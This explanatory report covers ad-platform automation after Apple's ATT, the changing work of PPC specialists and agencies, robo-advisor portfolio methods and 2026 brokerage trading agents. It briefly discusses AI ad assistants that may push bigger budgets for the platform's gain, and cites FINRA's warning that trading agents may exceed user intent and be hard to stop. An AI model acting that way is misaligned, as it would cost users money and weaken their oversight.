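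Apple says in its defence that its own advertising uses only data from its own services and doesn't link it with other companies' data. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, accepted that Apple may protect privacy more strictly than the law requires. But its preliminary view, set out in *Apple ändert Regeln für personalisierte Werbung in Apps*, was that the two prompts differed more than the different uses of data could justify.

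Apple also had a possible financial motive. It often takes a commission when people pay for apps but generally gets no share of the apps' advertising revenue, so it would gain if developers switched from advertising to charging users. Most developers did not switch. PPC Land reports that a four-year study by the economist Reinhold Kesler found ATT raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points.

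| Country | Outcome |
|---|---|
| France | Fine of €150 million in March 2025 |
| Italy | Fine of €98.6 million in December 2025 |
| Germany | Binding commitments in August 2026, with no fine and no finding that Apple broke the law |
| Poland | Binding commitments in October 2026, with no fine |
| Romania | Case still open in August 2026 |

In October 2025, Apple warned that lobbying might force it to withdraw ATT from the European Union, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025). It agreed to redesign the prompt instead. The new version drops the word "track", offers "Allow" and "Reject", and gives developers more room to explain why they want the data. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple told developers in September 2026 that the new prompt would be the only version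 available in five EU countries from iOS 27.2, and optional elsewhere in the EU. Apps throughout the EU will be able to ask users again after a year.

The German advertising association ZAW (2026) argues that the Bundeskartellamt's decision gives companies a substantial basis for claiming damages. The decision doesn't establish that Apple broke the law, so companies would probably still have to prove that it did.

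Poland's decision also requires Apple to supply monthly figures on how many people accept and refuse each prompt, before and after the redesign, according to Centrum.cz's *Apple dostal podmínku* (2026). If acceptance jumps when the wording changes, Apple's design choices will have caused some of the data loss. Lost data and platform power would then partly overlap as explanations for what happened to advertisers.

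### Automation before April 2021

Much of Google's advertising automation is older than ATT, so missing iPhone data can't explain why Google introduced it. Google stopped advertisers from opting out of looser keyword matching in 2014, then introduced automated app campaigns in 2015 and Smart Shopping campaigns in 2018.

Before ATT, nearly 93 percent of the Meta campaigns that Aridor and colleagues studied aimed for results outside Meta's platform, such as sales, so the advertisers were already relying on Meta's software to find likely buyers. After ATT, they moved little of their spending to goals that Meta could measure on its own platform, even though the software had less data.

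Performance Max opened to all advertisers seven months after ATT took effect, which is consistent with it being a response to ATT. But much of its advertising space is on Google's own services, where Google has its own data. When someone searches for "waterproof walking boots", Google can tell what they want without data from another company, though it may still have trouble finding out whether they bought any.

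ATT may have helped Performance Max by sending advertisers to Google. Among businesses that depended heavily on Meta, Google's share of advertising spending rose by 4.8 percentage points, while TikTok's didn't grow. Google's own data may not fully explain this shift, because in the months before Performance Max opened, the clearest gain within Google was in display advertising, much of which runs on outside sites and apps. The increase for Search was small enough to be due to chance.

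Lost data is a better explanation for Advantage+ shopping campaigns, which Meta launched in August 2022 after it had become worse at finding buyers. However, ATT also made automation less effective, since the 37 percent drop in click-through rate was in campaigns that relied on Meta's software to find buyers. Lost data would favour automation only if it made choosing audiences by hand even less effective. Neither study tests this, because Meta's software chose the viewers in both kinds of campaign being compared.

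A better test would compare shops whose customers mostly use iPhones with similar shops whose customers mostly use Android phones, which ATT doesn't cover. If advertisers automated because they lost data, the iPhone shops should have adopted Advantage+ sooner and put more of their budget into it.

Lost data also can't justify all the limits on what advertisers can see and control. It may be a good reason to recommend a broad audience, but Meta doesn't need to trace purchases to let advertisers opt out of Instagram. ATT left spending records intact, so it can't explain why Performance Max hid what each channel cost.

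## The changing work of search specialists and media agencies

Paid-search specialists run search advertising for an employer or for an agency's clients. They used to spend their week choosing keywords, setting bids and tracing sales. Now that software does much of this, they may have lost skills, moved to other tasks or lost their jobs.

The idea of deskilling comes mainly from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that managers take the planning out of a job and leave workers with simple tasks that almost anyone can learn, which makes the workers cheaper and easier to replace. Advertising doesn't fit this account neatly, because a supplier, not the specialist's employer, took over the execution and left her much of the planning. But the execution drew on a lot of her knowledge, such as which searches for boots come from people who are only browsing.

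| Possible change | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Deskilling | Employers ask for less knowledge or training, or specialists do worse on a test of skill than they used to |
| Change of tasks | Specialists spend their hours on different work |
| Loss of jobs | Fewer people do the work, after allowing for mergers and businesses that changed owner |

### A week with ten accounts

Before automated bidding, an agency specialist with ten accounts the size of the boot shop's might have spent two days a week on bids. When a keyword's conversion rate rose from 3 to 4 percent, for example, she could raise its bid from $1.50 to $2 and still pay $50 a sale. With 300 keywords in each account, she had 3,000 bids to maintain. She also read search reports for words to add or exclude, and checked which websites had carried her clients' advertisements.

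Reporting was slow too. In Smarter Ecommerce's podcast *State of PPC 2026* (2026), recorded at a trade conference, Frederick Vallaeys of Optmyzr describes a practitioner who spent six hours analysing an account by hand, then another six when the client asked for separate mobile figures. Vallaeys sells software that does this analysis in one click.

The specialist now spends more of her week on the information the software learns from. She checks that the shop's website records its sales correctly, agrees with the client what each conversion is worth, briefs designers and sets up tests. She also looks for features the platform has switched on by default, a job that Hayley Owen of Deutsch compared in Marketing Brew to "Whac-A-Mole".

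Suppose a website update makes the boot shop record every sale twice. The software now predicts a sale from 6 percent of clicks instead of 3 percent, so with a target of $50 per sale it values a click at $3 instead of $1.50. The reported cost per sale can stay at $50 while each real sale costs $100. The specialist can easily catch the error by comparing the platform's count with the shop's orders, if she thinks to check.

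### What specialists said in late 2025

A worldwide survey of 1,306 people who work in pay-per-click advertising ran from November 17 to December 24, 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Automating repetitive tasks tops agencies' AI playbook*. Search Engine Roundtable reports that 53 percent of respondents found the work harder than two years earlier, 16 percent found it easier and 31 percent saw little change. Swydo's *The Agency Survival Guide for 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024, 49 percent said it was getting harder.

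Those who found it harder most often blamed less insight from the platforms and less accuracy (62 percent each), followed by competition (45 percent) and loss of control (43 percent). Among the minority who found it easier, 45 percent credited better automated bidding.

Wijnand Meijer of TrueClicks, who led the survey, pointed out that "harder" could mean that campaigns are harder to run or that rising click prices make a client's targets harder to meet. Neither meaning suggests that the job now needs less skill, but a job can also get harder because people have less information, without requiring more skill.

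The companies behind the survey sell software and services to advertisers. According to PPCsurvey's *Global State of PPC*, they invited many of the respondents to an earlier edition themselves. Vallaeys acknowledged that the sample leans towards experts, who have the most control to lose. Small business owners who only occasionally check their campaigns probably never saw the survey.

Even these experts didn't reject automation. Although 48 percent complained that Performance Max lacked detailed control, 65 percent of its users were satisfied with the results. Respondents estimated that AI saved them an average of 5.2 hours a week. Vallaeys said scripts, short programs that apply fixed rules to an account, saved them more time than AI did.

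### Losing the skill to judge the software

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who operate industrial plants. Once a machine does the routine work, operators have to watch it and take over when something goes wrong. Their skills fade because they get little practice, yet they still have to handle the difficult cases. Bainbridge also warned that later operators would lack the experience of the first people to supervise an automated plant, who had learned by running it manually.

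A survey can't show whether advertising specialists have lost skills, because they may not notice what they have forgotten. Researchers could instead give specialists accounts with planted faults, such as sales counted twice, and see whether people who once set bids by hand find more of them. Without such tests, skill loss in advertising remains a reasonable but unproven worry.

Some of the lost skill may not matter. A specialist can usually pause the campaign and investigate, while a plant operator may have only minutes to prevent an accident. Specialists don't need to remember how to maintain 3,000 bids if they will never do it again. Losing a sense of what a click should cost would be worse. Someone who had spent years bidding $1.50 for the boot shop's clicks would be suspicious if they started costing $3.

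Bainbridge's warning about successors is easier to check against hiring figures. The Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), a British trade body, counts its member agencies' staff every year. IPA (2026) reports that the number aged 25 and under fell by 19.2 percent in the year to September 2025, from 3,632 to 2,936. This group made up about 14 percent of the workforce at the start of that year but 38 percent of the net reduction in staff. The number can fall without agencies dismissing anyone if they hire too few young people to replace those who turn 26.

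In-house marketing departments at US companies show a milder version of the same pattern. Taligence's *U.S. Marketing Hiring Remains Strong in Q2 2026* (2026) found that entry-level hiring was down 4 percent on the year, while open jobs for directors and above rose 17.3 percent. Taligence recruits senior marketers, so it has a commercial interest in that market.

Some agencies still hire beginners. PMG filled 80 of its 190 vacancies in 2025 with people early in their careers, according to Digiday's *‘There’s no room for purists’*, and focused its hiring on software development, engineering and AI automation. One of its directors said some applicants had relied on AI so heavily in interviews that they "didn't bring a point of view". PMG treats that as a warning sign, which suggests it still values human judgement.

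### Employment at agencies

The IPA's members employed 24,963 people in September 2025, 6.8 percent fewer than a year earlier. Media agencies, which plan and buy advertising, grew by 2.4 percent to 12,304 people, while creative and other agencies shrank by 14.3 percent. If automated bidding were destroying jobs, we would expect media agencies to shrink first. But the IPA's census has no separate figure for media staff who work on search, so growth elsewhere could be hiding cuts there.

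Only 8 percent of the agencies said they had reduced their workforce as a direct result of AI, but 24 percent expected to do so in the next year. Among media agencies, 10 percent expected to. The Media Leader's *Agency employment declines 6.8% as creative roles hollowed out* suggested that some agencies could be "AI-washing", or blaming AI for a downturn in their business.

The US advertising industry as a whole had 3,700 fewer jobs at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by Digiday.

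The PPC survey is more directly about the specialist's own job. It found that teams managing more than $1 million a month had, on average, 20 percent fewer people than two years earlier. Automation may explain much of this, but so may rising click prices. If clicks become more expensive, a small team's clients might raise their monthly spending from $900,000 to $1.1 million. The team would then join this group and lower the group's average size, even if the team worked the same way as before.

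### Mergers and lost clients

Job cuts at the largest agency groups have several causes, not all of which eliminate the work. Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG) together employed 128,200 people at the end of 2024 and 120,000 a year later, after Omnicom bought IPG. Campaign Asia's *Omnicom and IPG jointly cut headcount by 8,200 in 2025* (2026) reports that Omnicom expects to reach about 105,000 by mid-2028. Most of the cuts from the merger fall on administrative staff, according to Daily FT's *Omnicom to cut over 4,000 jobs, fold legacy ad brands*.

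| Cause | Example | What probably happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Lost clients | IPG shed 3,200 jobs in nine months after losing big accounts | Moves to another agency or to the client's own staff |
| Merger | Omnicom announced 4,000 redundancies | Some of it duplicated other work and disappears |
| Sale of businesses | Omnicom plans to take about 10,000 people off its payroll | Continues under another owner |
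| Offshoring | Omnicom is moving more jobs to low-cost locations | Continues in another country |
| Automation | 8 percent of IPA agencies report cuts because of AI | Software does it |

WPP, the largest British advertising group, has cut about 11,000 jobs since the start of 2025 and had 97,388 staff in June 2026. It had lost major clients to its French rival Publicis and others, according to The Business Times' *Ogilvy parent WPP to cut up to 1,000 more jobs by end-2026* (2026). Its chief executive, Cindy Rose, said past account losses were still holding the company back (LBC's *WPP axes jobs in cost-cutting efforts to drive profit recovery* (2026)).

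The groups' latest sales figures also suggest that clients have moved between agencies. Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* (2026) reports that organic growth, which excludes acquisitions, was 7.3 percent at Omnicom and 5 percent at Publicis in the third quarter of 2026. WPP's comparable revenue fell by 2.1 percent, according to Sostav's *WPP заявила о стабилизации бизнеса на фоне сокращения падения выручки* (2026). Automation alone doesn't explain WPP's decline well, because its rivals' clients can use the same software.

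But a group can increase its revenue and still replace staff with software. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* quotes a chief executive of a global agency group as saying, "By 2028, we'll double profits and halve the people." That is an ambition, and we can't check it against the company's results because the executive is unnamed.

Clients can also take the work back. In the PPC survey, 73 percent of in-house teams said they were committed to keeping the work fully internal, up from 44 percent two years earlier. This figure covers only existing in-house teams, so it doesn't measure how many advertisers are leaving agencies. Among agency clients, 20 percent said they were likely to replace some agency work with AI, and 12 percent said they were likely to change agency. Swydo, which highlights these figures, sells reporting software to agencies that are worried about losing clients.

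### Charging for work that takes less time

About one in five agencies in the survey still bills ongoing PPC work by the hour, including 25 percent in continental Europe and 12 percent in North America. Suppose an agency charges $100 an hour for an account that used to take 20 hours a month. If software cuts that to 16 hours, the monthly bill falls from $2,000 to $1,600. Meijer calls this giving yourself a pay cut. The agency loses income only if it can't fill the four hours with other paid work, but hourly billing gives even a busy agency less reason to work faster.

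Forrester expects agencies to move towards fixed fees and payment by results. A fixed fee of $2,000 lets the agency keep the benefit of working faster. It may also tempt the agency to let the software run unsupervised and collect the fee.

When an agency is paid by results, its fee depends on which sales are counted. If the boot shop pays its agency $5 for each reported sale, 60 sales earn the agency $300. Excluding searches for the shop's name would reduce the reported sales to 40 and the fee to $200, even if the other 20 customers still bought boots. An agency that charges a percentage of spending would also lose money by recommending a smaller budget.

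Agencies may also pay for the new tools themselves. Forrester's *The AI Cost Center Crisis* reports that they increasingly cover the cost of AI without charging clients for it.

### Assistants that run the account

The platforms now offer software agents for much of the specialist's remaining work. In December 2025, Google made Ads Advisor, which answers questions about campaigns and proposes changes, available to all English-language Google Ads accounts. In May 2026, it combined Ads Advisor with its assistants for website analytics and product listings under the name Ask Advisor, which is still in beta.

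Google's *Meet Ask Advisor, your new AI-powered collaborator* (2026) gives the example of a shop that types "find new customers for my hair care products", after which the agent collects the product details and sets up a campaign. PPC Land (2026) explains that Ads Advisor has always required the advertiser's approval before changing an account and that Ask Advisor extends this model. In August, Google added dashboards with automatic explanations and a comparison with the average results of similar businesses (Moser, *Evolve your marketing with new AI tools*, 2026).

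Besides Meta's business assistant, some advertisers have seen Manus, an AI agent that Meta acquired in December 2025, appear in Ads Manager. Jeremy Schulkin of Hawke Media tried it and told Marketing Brew that it was "bare bones".

Often the advertiser and the platform want the same thing. If Google rejects an advertisement because of a missing product detail, both gain when the agent finds the problem. Their interests differ over how much to spend. Suppose the boot shop's owner asks for more sales, and the agent suggests adding $1,500 to her $3,000 monthly budget. The extra money brings 20 more sales, at an advertising cost of $75 each. The reported CPA, which averages all her sales, rises only from $50 to $56.25, and that may look acceptable. But each new sale earns $50 before advertising, so the owner loses $500 on the extra spending, while Google receives another $1,500.

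That example doesn't show that Ask Advisor gives bad advice. But Google's tips for Performance Max include raising budgets and loosening targets, and an agent that draws on them would tend to recommend the same. It would be useful to know how often Ask Advisor recommends spending less, or moving money to Microsoft.

The automatic explanations also deserve suspicion. A Google screenshot described by PPC Land shows a 15 percent rise in sales and gives updated product descriptions as the reason. To support that explanation, Google would need to compare those products with ones whose descriptions stayed the same. Requiring approval helps only if the person approving a change can spot a weak explanation, so Bainbridge's problem applies here too.

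Meta's advertising system now accepts outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT, whose owners don't earn more when a shop spends more on Meta. These agents could still have other conflicts of interest. ChatGPT, for example, carries advertising, so its owner would benefit if it recommended moving the shop's budget there. Human agencies also have conflicts. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) predicts that they will rely more on principal trading, in which an agency buys advertising space itself and resells it to clients, usually at a profit.

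### Skills that a small firm could not hire

Without automation, many small firms would not have hired a good specialist. If an agency charged the boot shop $1,000 a month, it would have to produce 20 more sales from the same $3,000 of advertising to cover its fee, an increase of a third over what the shop sells now. Few specialists could promise that. The owner would more likely have managed the keywords herself in the evenings, and would probably have done it badly.

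Vallaeys makes this argument even though he sells tools to experts. He thinks Google simplified advertising so that everyone could use it, which is great for people who have never advertised but bad for experts who want control. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce says that automation helps small businesses while cutting down the "tall poppies". On this view, small businesses gain some of the advantage that specialists lose, but a survey of specialists would not show that gain.

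The argument is strong for bidding, where the shop gets software that no small firm could build, but weaker for measurement. Sobrado chose the conversion values for his own Meta campaign, but he was a former growth director. An owner without that background may not realize that her site counts sales twice, and an assistant that reads only the platform's figures may not detect the error. She could let the software run the campaign and pay a freelance specialist to check the conversion data for three hours every quarter. At $100 an hour, that averages $100 a month, which is what she earns on two pairs of boots before advertising costs.

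## How a robo-advisor turns answers into a portfolio

The saver with $10,000, like the boot shop's owner, is too small a client for most specialists. Traditional advisers often charge about 1 percent a year and want at least $1 million to manage, according to Wealthfront (2024), a US robo-advisor that accepts accounts from $500. One percent of her savings would be $100, which buys very little of an adviser's time.

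Wealthfront and its US competitor Betterment both publish how they choose a client's mix of index funds and keep her account close to it.

### From answers to a risk score

Wealthfront's *How did you create the questionnaire to determine my risk score?* explains that the questions measure both a saver's ability and her willingness to take risk. The company judges ability by estimating whether her retirement income will cover her likely spending. It judges willingness by asking how much risk she would accept and checking whether her answers agree. If she accepts a big risk in one answer and almost none in another, the company scores her below the average of the two.

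The final score runs from 0.5 to 10 in half-point steps and gives more weight to whichever part is more cautious. Wealthfront doesn't give the weights in its description of the method. If the lower part counted for two-thirds, a saver with 8 for willingness and 4 for ability would get about 5.5, compared with a simple average of 6.

Wealthfront's reason is that people overstate their tolerance for risk and may sell in a panic when markets fall. That seems sensible, but it makes the company's judgement part of the saver's goal. She can raise her score afterwards if she disagrees.

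Betterment focuses more on what the money is for. The company said in a 2016 interview with the CFA Institute that customers choose goals such as retirement, a safety net or a down payment on a house, and that Betterment recommends a portfolio based on the goal and the time left. Its main portfolio comes in 101 risk levels, each with a different percentage in shares, according to Betterment's *Investment Portfolios*. With "auto-adjust" on, Betterment gradually lowers the risk as the goal's date approaches.

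| | Wealthfront | Betterment |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Age, income, attitude to risk, tax details | Goal, time horizon, attitude to risk |
| Risk scale | 20 scores | 101 levels |
| Change of risk over time | The client updates her answers or score | Software can lower the risk as the date approaches |
| Rebalancing | After deposits, withdrawals and dividends, or when the mix drifts | After deposits, or when the mix drifts |

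### The mean-variance rule

The service still has to turn a score into a percentage of the portfolio to hold in shares. Most robo-advisors use mean-variance analysis, according to *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019). This method, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, weighs the average return expected from a portfolio (the mean) against how widely its returns vary (the variance).

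In the simplest case, the saver divides her money between shares and a safe account. Let w be the proportion she puts in shares, m the return she expects from shares above the safe rate, v the variance of that return and A her risk aversion. She wants to maximise

w × m − (A/2) × w² × v.

The first term is her expected gain, and the second is a penalty for risk. Putting slightly more in shares adds m to the gain and A × w × v to the penalty. She should stop when the two are equal, which gives

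**w = m / (A × v)**

Suppose shares return 5 percent a year more than the safe account, with a volatility (standard deviation) of 16 percent. The variance is 0.16², or 0.0256. With a risk aversion of 3, the saver should hold 0.05 / (3 × 0.0256), or 65 percent, in shares, and with a risk aversion of 6, 33 percent. If one changed answer moved her from 3 to 6, it would cut her holding in shares from about $6,500 to $3,300. On a scale with 20 or 101 steps, a single answer may move her much less.

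Clients don't know their risk aversion as a number, so the provider has to decide which answers amount to a 3 and which to a 6. Capponi and colleagues leave this step out of their model and assume that the client reports the number directly.

The provider's forecast matters as much as the client's answers. If the provider expects shares to beat the safe account by 4 percent instead of 5, the saver with a risk aversion of 3 should hold 52 percent in shares, although nothing about her has changed.

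### A portfolio of several funds

With several types of investment, the service also has to consider how they move together. Wealthfront solves this problem:

maximise μ′w

subject to w′Σw = σ².

Here w lists the proportion in each asset class, such as US shares or municipal bonds, and μ lists their expected returns after fees and tax. Σ records how much each class's returns vary and how closely they move with those of the others. The target volatility, σ, sets the amount of risk. Wealthfront solves the problem for 20 levels of risk and assigns each solution to a score.

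Suppose shares have a volatility of 16 percent, bonds have a volatility of 5 percent, and the two move independently. A portfolio with 60 percent in shares and 40 percent in bonds then has a volatility of 9.8 percent. This is lower than the weighted average of 11.6 percent because a bad year for shares is often an ordinary year for bonds.

Small errors in the forecasts can lead this formula to put nearly everything in one or two classes. To prevent that, Wealthfront caps US shares at 45 percent and most other classes at 35 percent each. It also tempers its own forecasts with the Black-Litterman model, which calculates the returns that would justify what investors as a whole already hold.

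Under the one-asset rule, for example, if investors on average have a risk aversion of 3 and hold 60 percent in shares, they must expect an excess return of 0.60 × 3 × 0.0256, or 4.6 percent. If the provider forecasts 6 percent and gives the two figures equal weight, it uses 5.3 percent, and the saver with a risk aversion of 3 holds 69 percent in shares instead of 78.

Wealthfront has seven sets of 20 portfolios. Three sets are for taxable accounts at different tax levels, three are for Californians' taxable accounts and one is for retirement accounts. A client gets one of these 140 standard portfolios unless she customises hers. To choose the tax level, Wealthfront asks for her filing status, income and state. Its research found that three tax levels come within 0.02 percentage points of the best possible return for clients outside California, so more levels would add almost nothing.

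### Answers that change too little or too much

Outside California, state tax rates don't affect which portfolio Wealthfront assigns. If the saver moves from Texas, which has no state income tax, to New York, which has a high one, Wealthfront recommends the same portfolio even though her answer has changed.

Other services have asked questions that didn't affect their risk assessment. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) summarises a 2018 study by Tertilt and Scholz of seven German, three British and three US robo-advisors. In the spring of 2016, the researchers entered different combinations of answers and recorded the resulting risk profiles and portfolios. The robo-advisors asked fewer questions on average than human advisers, and some didn't use all the answers they collected. A service might want an unused answer for its records, but the client will naturally assume that it affects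 her portfolio.

Most of the questionnaires also scored poorly on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the answers to related questions agree. Short questionnaires tend to score lower on this measure, so the poor scores are partly a result of the services keeping their questionnaires short to save clients time. The study covers only 13 services, and they may have changed their questions since.

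Even the order in which a questionnaire lists its answer choices can affect how people respond. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026) reports that it changed how experienced US investors answered common risk questions in a survey. The researchers then ran a randomised trial with a leading Chinese robo-advisor and found that the order affected clients' risk assessments and how much they invested. Among 6,440 people, reversing the order slightly lowered the share who invested, by about 2.5 percentage points.

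Services also recommend different levels of risk for the same person. For its *Robo advice 2021 Report* (2021), the investor association Better Finance gave several robo-advisors the same imaginary young investor, and they proposed portfolios ranging from very low to high risk. The portfolios' expected growth rates ranged from 1.90 to 11.69 percent a year. Over ten years, $10,000 would grow to about $12,100 at the lowest rate and $30,200 at the highest. Some of that gap may come from optimistic forecasts rather than riskier portfolios.

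### How often to ask again

The saver's attitude to risk may change when she has a child or loses her job. If the service never repeats its questions, its information goes out of date. But if it asks too often, it may treat her reaction to last month's market as a lasting change.

Capponi and colleagues build this reaction into their model:

reported risk aversion = true risk aversion × e^(−β × average monthly surprise)

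The surprise is how far the market's return has exceeded expectations since the service last asked, and β measures how strongly the client reacts. Suppose β is 4 and the market has fallen short by an average of 5 percentage points a month. A saver whose true risk aversion is 3 will then report about 3.7, and the rule will cut the share of her portfolio in stocks from 65 to 53 percent. Waiting longer between questions reduces this error because good and bad months partly cancel out.

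How often the service should ask depends on the client. It should ask constantly if she never overreacts, and only once if her circumstances never change. For most people, the best interval is somewhere in between.

For example, take a client with a β of 4, a 5 percent chance each month of a shift in her attitude to risk, and a market with 20 percent annual volatility. With the size of shift that Capponi and colleagues use in their examples, their approximate formula gives these average errors in the service's estimate of her risk tolerance:

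| Time between questions | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% |
| 4 months | 12% |
| 12 months | 18% |

For this client, asking every month is as bad as asking once a year. A real service would have to estimate β and the chance of a change for each client, which is hard from a few answers.

Wealthfront recommends that clients review their score every year but consider changing it only about every three years, unless their finances change significantly. Capponi and colleagues quote an earlier Wealthfront rule that limited clients to one change a month. The company also encouraged anyone who tried to make more than three changes in a year to find another manager.

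A service might even do better by ignoring the client's wishes. Capponi and colleagues simulated portfolios that start with 60 percent in shares and varied that proportion during recessions. Cutting it to 42 percent gave an average total return of 74 percent over ten years. Staying at 60 percent gave 88 percent, and raising it to 78 percent gave 104 percent, though with a wider range of results. They recommend keeping the proportion constant, partly because it's hard to recognise a recession in time.

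The recommendation makes sense for someone who is only nervous. But a saver who may lose her job has a good reason to want fewer shares, since she might need the money soon. If the service persuades her not to sell, it changes her goal as well as how it carries that goal out. To tell the two cases apart, a questionnaire would have to ask why a saver wants less risk.

### Rebalancing and tax-loss harvesting

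In the earlier example, the software sold $480 of shares from a portfolio with $7,200 in shares and $4,000 in bonds. If the saver deposits $800 instead, the software can put it all into bonds and get back to 60 percent in shares without selling anything. Wealthfront uses deposits and dividends this way. Betterment told the CFA Institute that it might put a whole $500 deposit into a single fund if the client held too little of it.

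When no new money arrives, both companies generally wait to trade until the portfolio has drifted far enough from its target, rather than trading on fixed dates. Waiting can reduce taxes. The $480 sale would include $80 of profit, on which the investor would owe $12 at a 15 percent tax rate. Wealthfront says its software compares such costs with the benefit of returning to the target.

Wealthfront also checks daily for chances to reduce the client's tax bill by selling investments that have fallen in value, a practice called tax-loss harvesting. Suppose the saver's $6,000 share fund falls to $5,000. The software sells it, records a $1,000 loss and buys a similar fund, so she still owns shares if the market recovers. US law lets investors deduct up to $3,000 of net losses a year from ordinary income. At a 24 percent tax rate, her $1,000 loss saves her $240.

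She may have to pay some of that back later. If the new fund recovers to $6,000 and she sells it after more than a year, she has a $1,000 gain. At 15 percent, she owes $150, so she keeps $90 of what she saved and has had the use of the other $150 until then. If the original loss had offset a gain taxed at 15 percent, she would have saved $150 and later paid $150, so her only benefit would have been the delay. Harvesting doesn't help inside a retirement account, because she doesn't pay tax on each gain there.

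The software can't buy back the same fund right away, because US tax law disallows the loss if the investor buys a "substantially identical" investment within 30 days before or after the sale. The rule also covers purchases in her accounts at other companies, which the robo-advisor may not have access to.

### Mostly fixed rules

Very little of this resembles the machine learning in automated advertising. Wealthfront uses statistics to estimate risks and returns from market data, but it doesn't describe a model that learns from a client's behaviour which portfolio suits her. Fixed formulas turn her answers into a score, and staff revise the portfolios from time to time. Betterment says its staff develop and oversee its investment process.

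Advertising software has much more data to learn from than a robo-advisor does. Meta can find out within days whether people clicked and bought, and it has millions of examples. A robo-advisory firm may have to wait 30 years to find out whether a retirement portfolio was adequate, and even then it may not know whether a poor result came from bad advice or bad luck.

Fixed rules also make the service easier to test. Tertilt and Scholz could enter answers and see the recommendations without logging in, so a saver could do the same before investing. By contrast, the boot shop's owner can't preview which searches Performance Max would buy ads on if she changed her target.

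### What the client can see and change

The saver can see every fund she owns, check what the software has traded, change her risk score and withdraw her money. The boot shop's owner still can't see what she spent on each outside website.

The saver has less say over individual trades because she gives Betterment discretionary authority to buy and sell without asking her each time. In the usual arrangement that Capponi and colleagues describe, a client can adjust the overall risk but can't choose which holdings change. Wealthfront, however, lets clients customise a portfolio from its selection of funds.

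Wealthfront also lets clients keep their existing mix when it introduces a new one, because switching could cause a tax bill. Google gave advertisers less choice in 2022, when it converted their Smart Shopping campaigns to Performance Max.

Many clients can also question a recommendation in person. In a review for the research firm Morningstar, Tran, Culloton and colleagues (2025) found that independent robo-advisors with no human contact had become rare.

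### Trading agents that follow written instructions

In 2026, several brokerages began offering language-model agents that trade on plain-English instructions. A customer of Public (2026), a US brokerage, might tell an agent to move money into her investments whenever her bank balance exceeds $20,000. The agent asks follow-up questions about timing and conditions before she activates it. She can read a log of its actions and pause or edit it at any time.

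Robinhood, a much larger US brokerage, first let customers connect their own agents in May. In late September it began offering built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent can carry out a simple order, such as buying $200 of Ford shares, or run overnight looking for opportunities.

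The Ford order leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. The overnight search is much closer to goal-and-budget delegation, because the customer supplies money and a broad aim and the agent finds the trades. Robinhood gives the agent a separate account, so the customer can limit how much money the agent controls. She can also cap the size of its trades or require her approval for each one.

These services differ from robo-advisors in who takes responsibility for the choice of investments. Capponi and colleagues note that US robo-advisors have a legal duty to act in the client's best interest. Robinhood says that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and Public makes its customers solely responsible for deciding whether a strategy suits them. If the saver tells an agent to make her $10,000 grow, it may start trading without finding out that she needs the money for a house next year.

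The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerages, has warned that AI agents may go beyond what a user intended or make decisions that are hard to follow, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Robinhood warns in its risk disclosure that agentic trading can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

It's too early to tell how much people will use these agents. The head of the brokerage Moomoo's US business estimated that they could account for about 20 percent of its trading volume by the end of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. Robinhood told Roberts that customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so the figure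 probably includes requests for prices and account data as well as trades. A customer could reasonably approve two or three trades a day, but her approval would be a weak safeguard if her agent proposed dozens.

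## What investors gained and lost with robo-advisors

Robo-advisors generally move people into more diversified portfolios, and the biggest gains seem to go to those whose own portfolios were poorly diversified. The effect on investors' wealth is harder to measure. People choose when to join, perhaps because they already want to change how they invest, so a before-and-after comparison can include changes they would have made anyway.

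### Clients who owned one or two stocks

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a tool that an Indian broker introduced in July 2015. The tool proposed new proportions for the stocks a client owned, could include as many as 15 others, and placed all the trades once the client approved the proposal with one click. This approval step meant that clients delegated less than Wealthfront clients do.

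Clients who had owned only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, according to the working-paper version by D'Acunto and colleagues (2018). Their portfolios became less volatile and did better relative to the market. Clients with more than ten stocks ended up owning slightly fewer stocks, traded more and paid more in fees, with no clear improvement in returns. On average, clients' tendency to sell winning stocks more readily than losing ones fell by about 30 percent.

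The tool's users were wealthier and more active than the broker's other clients. To reduce the effect of this selection, the researchers looked at days when the broker's staff phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it that day with clients the staff called but could not reach.

The users' monthly returns improved by about 3 percentage points relative to those of clients the staff couldn't reach by phone, but their volatility didn't fall. A monthly gain that large is unlikely to last. The tool relied on only three years of prices and probably favoured stocks that had recently risen. The comparison also doesn't remove selection bias, because people who answer and agree to try a tool may differ from those who don't pick up. A fairer comparison would have included everyone the staff reached, whether or not they used the tool.

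### Vanguard's clients paid less for funds and more for advice

The fund company Vanguard runs a service that invests automatically but gives clients a human adviser. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, followed 55,202 people who had managed their own Vanguard accounts and joined the service between 2015 and 2017. The clients' average age was 64, and the median client had about $408,000 invested.

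| Average portfolio | One month before joining | Six months after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

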